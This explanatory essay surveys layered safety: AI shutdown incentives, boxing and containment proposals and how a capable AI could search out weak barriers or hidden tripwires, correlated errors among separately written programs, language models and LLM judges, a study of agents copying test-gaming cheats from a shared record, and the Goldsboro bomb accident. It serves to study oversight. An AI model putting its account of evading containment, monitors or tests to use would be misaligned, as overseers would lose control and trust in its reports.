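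Nayebi's switch-access score could give the assistant a reason to keep the switch working, depending on the version. The 2025 version compared the switch after the assistant's move with the switch before it, so the assistant would have lost points for letting the wiring fail. The 2026 version compares the result with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant loses nothing by ignoring wiring that would have failed anyway. Read literally, the 2026 formula even penalizes a repair, because it counts any difference from inaction.

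Combining the three would therefore not close the gap they share. To close it, designers could make maintenance part of the agent's ordinary task. If a working button added 0.2 to the agent's utility in normal operation, the indifferent agent would give up 0.1 to repair it, but not 0.3. Designers could also have people test the button on a schedule, which would find worn wiring regardless of the agent's preferences.

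## Layered containment and the problem of a capable adversary

The shutdown designs are intended to remove an agent's motive to resist control. If that motive remains, containment is meant to make it hard for a hostile system to do damage. BoMAI's sealed room is part of a proof about the agent's incentives, but most containment proposals have no such proof. They combine many imperfect barriers and rely on the system not getting past all of them.

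Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyzed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found that even this kind of AI presents considerable challenges. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated the problem more like ordinary computer security. They looked up known faults in the main products for isolating a program from the rest of a computer. In every product they checked, someone had discovered a critical fault within the previous two years, and new faults were appearing so fast that many more probably remained.

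They therefore recommend what engineers call diversity, which here means combining products that work in different ways so that a fault in one doesn't compromise the whole container. Their five categories of technique include physical disconnection from the internet, limits set by the operating system, and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Techniques from the same category tend to share strengths and limitations, so adding one from a different category usually helps more.

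Babcock and colleagues also want intrusion detection, so that developers notice an attempt to break a barrier and can shut the AI down. Suppose a system has to break four barriers, and each attempt on a barrier succeeds one time in ten. Without detection, a system that keeps its progress gets out after about 40 attempts, and a fifth barrier would only raise that to about 50. If every failed attempt sends it back to the start, it needs about 10,000 runs to get past the four barriers. If the developers detect the first failed attempt and shut the system down for good, its chance of getting out is 1 in 10,000.

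### Turchin's four levels

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) tried to design a system, modeled on the defenses of a nuclear power plant, that combined every known idea for boxing an AI. "Treacherous turn" is philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI turns against its owners.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Reactor physics that limits a runaway chain reaction | Goals and architecture that make harm less likely |
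| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency control rods | Limits on self-improvement, and circuit breakers that stop an AI when it behaves abnormally |
| Isolation | A concrete containment building | A box with restricted communication |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has already escaped |

Turchin expects most of the protection to come from the inner levels, because it is easier to stop a chain reaction early than to contain an explosion. A boxed AI that isn't yet superintelligent has to find improvements to itself that it is clever enough to make and that observers won't notice. These demands conflict, since the most effective improvements, such as building and testing a copy of itself, would visibly change the computer's workload. A monitor might also briefly be able to read the AI's plan before the AI thinks of hiding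 it. Turchin acknowledges that this requires readable reasoning, which most neural networks of the time didn't have.

The outer levels are weaker. Turchin gives the box about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and agrees with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that people who need the box have most likely already failed. The outside measures are also less promising than their nuclear counterparts, because radioactive contamination diminishes with distance and time, while an escaped AI can gain resources and become harder to stop.

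Turchin proposes containment in addition to giving an AI good goals, not as a substitute. Turchin argues that an imperfect box is worth having because nobody has found a reliable way to give an AI such goals. Chernobyl supports the general case for layers of protection, because the plant had no concrete containment building.

### Thirty measures that usually fail

If *N* independent backups each fail with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail, *p*^*N*, can be small even when each backup is poor. (An informal version of the argument gives this as (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is the chance that they all *work*. By that formula, four methods that each fail nine times in ten would be safer than four that each fail one time in ten.) Turchin lists about 30 measures and supposes that each fails 90% of the time:

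0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

So thirty measures that each work only 10% of the time would together succeed about 96% of the time if they were independent backups, but many of them aren't. For example, Turchin treats detecting abnormal behavior and shutting the AI down as different problems, each with its own list of solutions. But an alarm protects nobody if the shutdown doesn't work, and an automatic shutdown needs an alarm to trigger it, so both have to work. At 10% each, the pair fails 99% of the time, whereas counting them as backups gives a failure rate of 81%. In the extreme case, if all thirty measures formed fifteen such pairs, the overall failure rate would be 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%.

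Some measures also work against each other. Turchin suggests making the AI's reasoning readable to a monitor and scrambling its code so that the AI can't understand and improve itself. Turchin admits that scrambling is the opposite of the transparency that other safety proposals call for. Designers might be able to do both in different parts of the system, but they can't just multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both measures fail.

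The monitors also share the assumption that a failing AI will decide to turn against people. An AI can do harm without deciding to, and then there is no rebellion for the monitors to detect. Turchin takes an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it calculates that this will lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems.

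### The search as a common cause

An AI system that is trying to escape containment, unlike neutrons in a reactor, may search every barrier for weaknesses. The better it is at searching, the more likely each barrier is to fail, so its ability is a common cause of failure even if the barriers have nothing else in common.

Suppose Turchin's thirty measures still fail 90% of the time on average, but the designers don't know how capable the AI is. There is an even chance that it is weak or strong. A weak AI defeats each measure 80% of the time, independently, and a strong one defeats them all. The chance that all thirty fail is now

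0.5 × 0.8³⁰ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.50

which is about twelve times the independent figure of 0.042, and another thirty measures would leave it at 0.50. The same containment is excellent against the weak AI, which gets out about once in 800 tries, and useless against the strong one. Each failure is also bad news about the remaining measures. By the time ten have failed, the AI is probably the strong one, and the chance that the next measure fails has risen from 90% to 98%.

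A search can also find the least protected route. Suppose a box has ten exits, nine each behind four independent barriers and one behind a single barrier, and each barrier fails one time in ten. A hazard that reaches a random exit gets out about 1% of the time. A system that finds the weak exit gets out 10% of the time, however many barriers the designers add to the other nine.

Turchin recognizes the problem. Yudkowsky objects to estimates that multiply many small probabilities together, and Turchin suggests this may be partly because an agent with enough optimization power (skill at finding plans that achieve its goals) will pass every stage. Such an agent might also find a way around the stages.

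### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* goes further, arguing that designers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt people. If the plan is for an AI to look for an escape and find none, the designers have to rule out every kind of strategy it might consider, including kinds they haven't imagined. Even if they succeeded, it would be hard for them to be confident of it. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky recommends that designers first think as if boxes and similar measures don't exist, so that they concentrate on building an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, however much power it has.

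Designers can add the barriers afterward. Arbital still recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet as a fallback. It uses Turchin's example of the nuclear containment building to make a different point. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan on a meltdown and rely on the shell to contain it.

Turchin and Arbital disagree mainly about whether to count the box in a safety argument. Turchin includes it when multiplying failure rates, so an escape attempt that the box stops is a success for the system. Arbital holds that the same attempt should shock the designers and lead them to look for the assumption that failed. Arbital's approach is better for a capable AI, because an escape attempt shows that the AI's goals are wrong, and the box may not hold the next time.

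But designers can't simply decide not to run the search, because a clever enough AI with almost any goal will also look for ways to stay on. Arbital calls preventing such secondary searches a major open problem. Designers who accept the principle therefore can't be sure they have satisfied it, and they still need a fallback.

### "A game of engineering cleverness"

The same dispute came up in the 2019 forum discussion of the counterfactual oracle. One participant complained that such designs seem to rely on winning "a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence, and thought the designers were too likely to forget some corner case. Another asked what part of AI safety *doesn't* fit that description.

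The critic answered that some proposals make an AI less likely to work against people in the first place, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to help a person while learning what that person wants. The critic didn't expect it to work in general as formulated, but thought it contained an insight about the cause of conflict. A good proposal would explain why manipulation happens and give principled reasons to think the design prevents at least some of the causes.

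The counterfactual oracle does have an explanation of this kind, since it removes the reward for manipulating a reader. The critic replied that this moves the difficulty to the automatic grader, which must then be secure against a superintelligence while no person is checking the answers.

When Alex Turner commented on Dai's post with a similar point about the grader, Dai asked whether Turner thought the precautions made little difference to the risk, or reduced it a lot but still left it unacceptably high. Designers should look for something else if the precautions make little difference, but if they help a lot and still aren't enough, designers should keep them and add something that fails for different reasons.

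The reply that all safety work is a contest of cleverness is only partly right. Removing a motive also takes careful engineering, and the shutdown designs show how easily it can go wrong. But an AI that wants to escape has a reason to look for every mistake its designers made, while a mistake in removing a motive doesn't necessarily leave them facing an AI that is looking for it. The indifferent agent doesn't repair the worn wiring of its shutdown button because repairs use resources, but it has no reason to look for other wiring to damage.

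### Hiding the safeguards

An AI can't plan around a safeguard it doesn't know about, and it may not be able to investigate without setting off an alarm. Babcock and colleagues note that security experts usually distrust secrecy as a defense, but argue that containment is different because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. They suggest keeping the details of tripwires, which shut the AI down at signs of danger, out of the memory it can read. Turchin goes further and would keep the AI from knowing that anyone monitors its thoughts. A thought about the monitor might be enough on its own to trigger a shutdown.

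This is a good reply when the AI has to guess and a wrong guess ends its run. But it depends on researchers controlling what information the AI gets, and they have much less of that control when a language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, which includes papers about containment. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI able to run experiments might work out its surroundings without being told. They also see a conflict between restricting information and teaching an AI what people value, because the same information could help it manipulate them.

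Secrecy can become a shared weakness too. If the AI reads one document describing all the hidden safeguards, none of them is protected by secrecy any longer. Secrecy also makes the safety argument harder to check. Babcock and colleagues believe that good security requires time and careful review by many independent experts, but what those experts publish could end up in the next AI's training data.

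### Weakening the search

Some safeguards, such as limits on computing power or memory, reduce the AI's ability to search, which makes every other barrier more likely to hold. In the case where the AI had an even chance of being weak or strong, thirty extra barriers made almost no difference. Cutting the chance of a strong AI from 50% to 5% would instead lower the overall failure rate from 50% to about 5%.

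Turchin also suggests adding noise to the AI's internal workings. The noise would spoil some answers, but for tasks such as proving theorems, people can check the results and discard the bad ones. A long escape plan would be harder to carry out, because one error could ruin it and the AI couldn't discard the failed attempt. All these limits make the AI less useful, which gives developers a reason to loosen them.

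### Which systems layers can contain

Turchin's case is strongest for an AI of roughly human ability. Turchin considers the full set of measures extremely redundant for weaker systems, although parts of it might suit home robots or self-driving cars. Turchin guesses that people could contain an AI as capable as about ten people working together, but that one as capable as more than a thousand could break most of the defenses. Both numbers are intuitive, as Turchin says of the lower one. Turchin expects attempts to control a superintelligence to fail, and wants containment to prevent one from arising.

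Babcock and colleagues likewise see containment as a way to test AI systems while researchers develop safer ones, not as a long-term solution. Arbital's principle is about sufficiently advanced AI, so much of the apparent disagreement concerns different systems. Layers can contain weaker systems, but if a system can defeat every layer, the argument for layering fails and safety depends on the system's goals.

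Developers may not know how capable their AI is, so Babcock and colleagues propose three degrees of containment. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and suits groups that don't think they have a human-level AI but want to make sure that one doesn't escape before they notice it. Medium containment adds modest costs and suits groups that may be close to human-level AI. Heavy containment is for superintelligence and might, for example, restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers. Researchers would need tests to decide when to move to heavier containment, and an unsafe AI would have a reason to falsify the results. Disconnecting the AI from the internet doesn't protect the tests or the monitoring equipment, so those need their own safeguards.

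The risk of failure also grows the more often people use the AI. Turchin calculates that if an oracle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error on each question, it has about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions without one. Over 100,000 questions, at least one error is almost certain. Turchin therefore recommends using the most capable systems rarely, and asking them for things that reduce the need to use them again, such as the code for a narrower program that searches for life-extending drugs. This reduces the number of questions, but people then have to run a program written by the system they were trying to contain.

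## Programs written by separate teams, and errors shared by language models

Turchin's estimate for thirty containment measures came from multiplying guessed failure rates, which assumes that the measures fail independently. Researchers have checked that assumption for computer programs by counting failures in N-version programming, in which *N* teams separately write the same program from the same specification. All the versions receive the same input, and a voter takes the majority's output. With three versions, one faulty program does no harm as long as the other two are right.

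The method assumes that teams who never talk to each other will make different mistakes. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control traffic around Gothenburg. The railway's signals turned red if the programs disagreed, which gave no protection against a mistake that both programs made.

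### The launch interceptor experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students to write versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

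Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They worked from the same requirements document and were told not to discuss the project with one another. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

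Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each version had to produce 241 true-or-false values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on the other 119. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

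Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the versions were independent. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was ten times the expected one, a difference of 100.51 standard deviations. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% level.

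Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Each program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to treat one point as the corner of an angle and check whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, since either can occur depending on which point is the corner. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One version failed 231 times because of this mistake and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true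 when the computer rounds its numbers.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment with N-version programming, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%. Voting therefore removed about 94% of the failures, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that the method is useless. But an engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have multiplied their failure rates, predicted a rate of about 0.0001% for a group of three, and underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

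### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process rather than the disciplined one the method requires. In their view, the programs were short, the acceptance test was too small, and nobody had imposed a development standard. They also cited a contrary result from a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that programmers removed before acceptance.

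In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which defeats a voter. Nobody had tested the six UCLA programs for independence.

They also doubted that the UCLA programs were very diverse, because the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms. Their own was six pages long and described only what the program should do. A detailed specification makes the versions easier to compare at intermediate steps, but it gives the teams less room to do things differently.

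Joseph raised a better objection, about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and the system can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has still failed. That is true for an interceptor, but a railway can stop its trains by turning the signals red. The distinction didn't affect their data, though, because they reported that voting on each of the 241 values separately gave identical results, and two wrong answers to a true-or-false question are always the same.

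The most useful reply to the critics came from repeating the experiment. NASA and four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included Kelly, also found that the failures weren't independent. Lyu, writing with Cai and Vouk, still called the matter "a debatable topic" years later in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. By then two experiments had measured some dependence, though how much of it a better process would remove is open to debate.

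### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never communicate can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Unlike the beta-factor model, their model doesn't require an event that disables every program at once.

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work in isolation, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet gives

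P(both fail) = 𝔼(θ²) = [𝔼(θ)]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

For instance, suppose one input in ten is hard, and each program fails on hard inputs half the time and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But on a hard input both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so across all inputs they both fail 2.5% of the time. Once one program has failed, the input must be hard, and the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

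Voting can do even worse than that figure suggests. In the table, the share of hard inputs stays at one in ten, while the number of programs that fail on a hard input varies.

| Programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1.04% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 60% | 6% | 6.48% | 1.04% |

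When half of all programs fail on the hard inputs, a vote among three is no better than a single program. When more than half fail, the majority is usually wrong on those inputs, and adding versions makes the system less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely but possible. In a milder example they considered reasonable, each version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. The system needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

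In this model, failures are dependent because some inputs are harder than others, so a difficult task alone doesn't make them dependent. If every input caused 30% of programs to fail, failures would be frequent but independent. The result is also an average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may have no failures in common.

Engineers can rarely put numbers into the formula for a real system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because the variance is hard to estimate. But the model shows that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently.

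### Deliberately different methods

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that every team draws on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different development methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the shares of programs that fail under methods A and B, then

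P(both fail) = 𝔼(θ_A · θ_B) = 𝔼(θ_A) · 𝔼(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and zero if an input's difficulty for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

In the earlier example, suppose each method has its own hard tenth of the inputs, on which half of its programs fail. If the two tenths are the same, two programs, one from each method, both fail on 2.5% of inputs, as before. If the tenths are unrelated, they overlap on 1% of inputs, and both programs fail on 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25% of inputs, the same rate as if their failures were independent. If the tenths don't overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than independence.

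So when two methods are equally good in this sense, mixing them can't make joint failures more common and usually makes them rarer. This supports using different methods more strongly than it supports isolating the teams. But the benefit depends on different inputs being hard for each method, which a different programming language or employer doesn't guarantee. The same reasoning supports building a nuclear reactor's two protection systems on different technologies.

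### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Developers used N-version programming mostly in safety-critical systems because *N* versions cost around *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try the method again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the launch interceptor specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages to get 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

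| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with joint failures, expected if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Inputs with joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

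The agents wrote better programs than the students, and their joint failures exceeded the number expected if programs failed independently by a smaller factor. Yet voting removed a smaller share of the agents' failures, about two-thirds compared with 94% of the students'.

This happened because the agents' failures were concentrated on the same few hundred inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. The statistical test counts such an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so it understates how badly a vote will do.

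Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes *through* all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. The mistake doesn't depend on the programming language, and it appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in programs from different companies' models.

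Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But a group can't fail if two of its members are perfect, which is true of 10,296 of those groups. Of the 7,000 groups with at least two imperfect members, 22% never failed. One very bad program also produced more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes those. Voting therefore protects someone who can't tell which programs are bad, but it does much less about a mistake that many of them share.

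Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic checks, they compared which tests each pair of programs failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. This fits the Eckhardt–Lee account. It also means that a vote among programs helps least on unusual inputs, where people might most want it.

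Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the gain that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the gain was 24% of what independent failures would have produced. Mixing languages made a small difference, and asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost none.

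However, the groups of five from a single model solved more problems, 94% against 91%. The stronger models probably supplied more of these groups, since more of their programs passed the basic checks. A group of strong programs can beat a more diverse group even if it gains little from the vote.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

A voter that compares programs' outputs can detect errors when the programs are wrong in different ways, but not when most of them give the same wrong answer. Researchers can use multiple-choice tests to measure this kind of agreement across hundreds of language models.

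Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, against 13% for random mistakes.

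Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and this happens more often with accurate models. But if most models choose a tempting option that really is wrong, a majority vote will still give the wrong answer.

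*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote among models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

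### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or supervise another, and shared errors weaken that check. For example, suppose a judge model approves an answer to a four-option question only if it matches the judge's own answer. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the model it grades, and picks its wrong option at random, it approves about 3% of that model's wrong answers. If instead the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the wrong answers, nine times as many.

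Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

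Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

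They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, checks by other AI systems will become less independent just as people come to need them more, because stronger models' mistakes are harder for people to find. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old, and it doesn't establish why the mistakes converge.

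Goel and colleagues suggest measuring safeguards in the same way. They cite a finding about unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later researchers found that the two worked similarly. Designers who counted them as separate layers would be close to counting the same safeguard twice.

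### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these measurements concern systems that work separately. AI agents often work in teams and read one another's output, so agents that start out independent can become dependent while they run.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

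Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, and an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These rates show how much protection a vote could lose. Suppose three agents do the same task and the majority's version is used. If each cheats 4% of the time, independently, a majority cheats about 0.5% of the time. If they instead work in turn and read the record, and the rate rises to 94% once an accepted cheat appears, a majority cheats about 7.6% of the time. That is roughly 16 times as often, with the same models and instructions.

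An AI reviewer that read the submissions approved only one cheat in 172, but this didn't stop other agents from learning the trick. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents were much less effective once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if it was already labeled as accepted. An automatic check that wrongly accepts a submission can therefore also weaken the warnings that might have corrected the error. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

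Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

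A team of different models might resist the spread of cheating better. In all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so designers can't assume that one company's models will always resist copying.

When several agents check one another, designers can have each agent submit its work before seeing the others'. This preserves whatever independence the agents started with, but it stops them from building on each other's results, which is often the reason for using a team. Vaid would keep the shared record, but recommends that the system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests and that warnings reach the team before anything is accepted.

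## The Goldsboro bombs and the redesign of nuclear weapon safety

Just as one difficult input can cause mistakes in several separately written programs, one accident can defeat several safety devices in a hydrogen bomb, even if every device works as designed. This happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in midair while carrying two bombs with yields of about four megatons each.

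In earlier American nuclear weapons, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the high explosives until they armed the weapon, a simpler safeguard that people could check by looking. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a later official review, which found that this separation had made weapons safe in a "visible and almost absolute manner". Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material built in so that bombers on alert could use them at once. The argument for their safety depended partly on a count of devices. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the risk of an accidental detonation was negligible, partly because a detonation required "four separate control mechanisms".

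### What happened to each device

The bomber was on an airborne-alert mission when fuel began to leak from its right wing. The pilot lost control at about 10,000 feet while preparing to land. Five of the eight crew members survived. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) records their statements that both bombs were still aboard when they bailed out and that every switch was set to safe. Bickelman worked for Sandia, the weapons laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and firing components.

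Before a deliberate drop, the crew pull out the bomb's safing pins with a lanyard that runs to the cockpit. They also send a 28-volt signal that turns the bomb's Arm/Safe Switch to "arm". As the bomb leaves the aircraft, its arming rods come out and start a pulse generator, which begins the rest of the sequence. The table combines Bickelman's findings with those of an official observer from the Atomic Energy Commission.

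| Device | What normally operates it | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | The crew's lanyard | Came out | Came out |
| Arming rods and pulse generator | Separation from the aircraft | Operated | Operated |
| Low-voltage battery | The generator's pulse | Fired | Fired |
| Barometric switch | A long enough fall | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Timer | The generator's pulse | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
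| High-voltage battery | The end of the timer's run | Fired | Did not fire |
| Impact sensor in the nose | Hitting the ground | Crushed | Crushed |
| Arm/Safe Switch | A 28-volt signal from the cockpit | Safe | Safe, but the indicator read "arm" |
| High-voltage safing switch | Current through the Arm/Safe Switch | Safe | Broke on impact |

The breakup started this sequence by twisting the aircraft until the pins came out. The pinholes on Bomb 1 were undamaged, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as they would have if someone had pulled the lanyard. The bomb then fell, its parachute opened, and the slow descent gave the timer long enough to finish. According to the official review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), the later steps "followed as a natural consequence" of the bomb falling free once its generator could operate.

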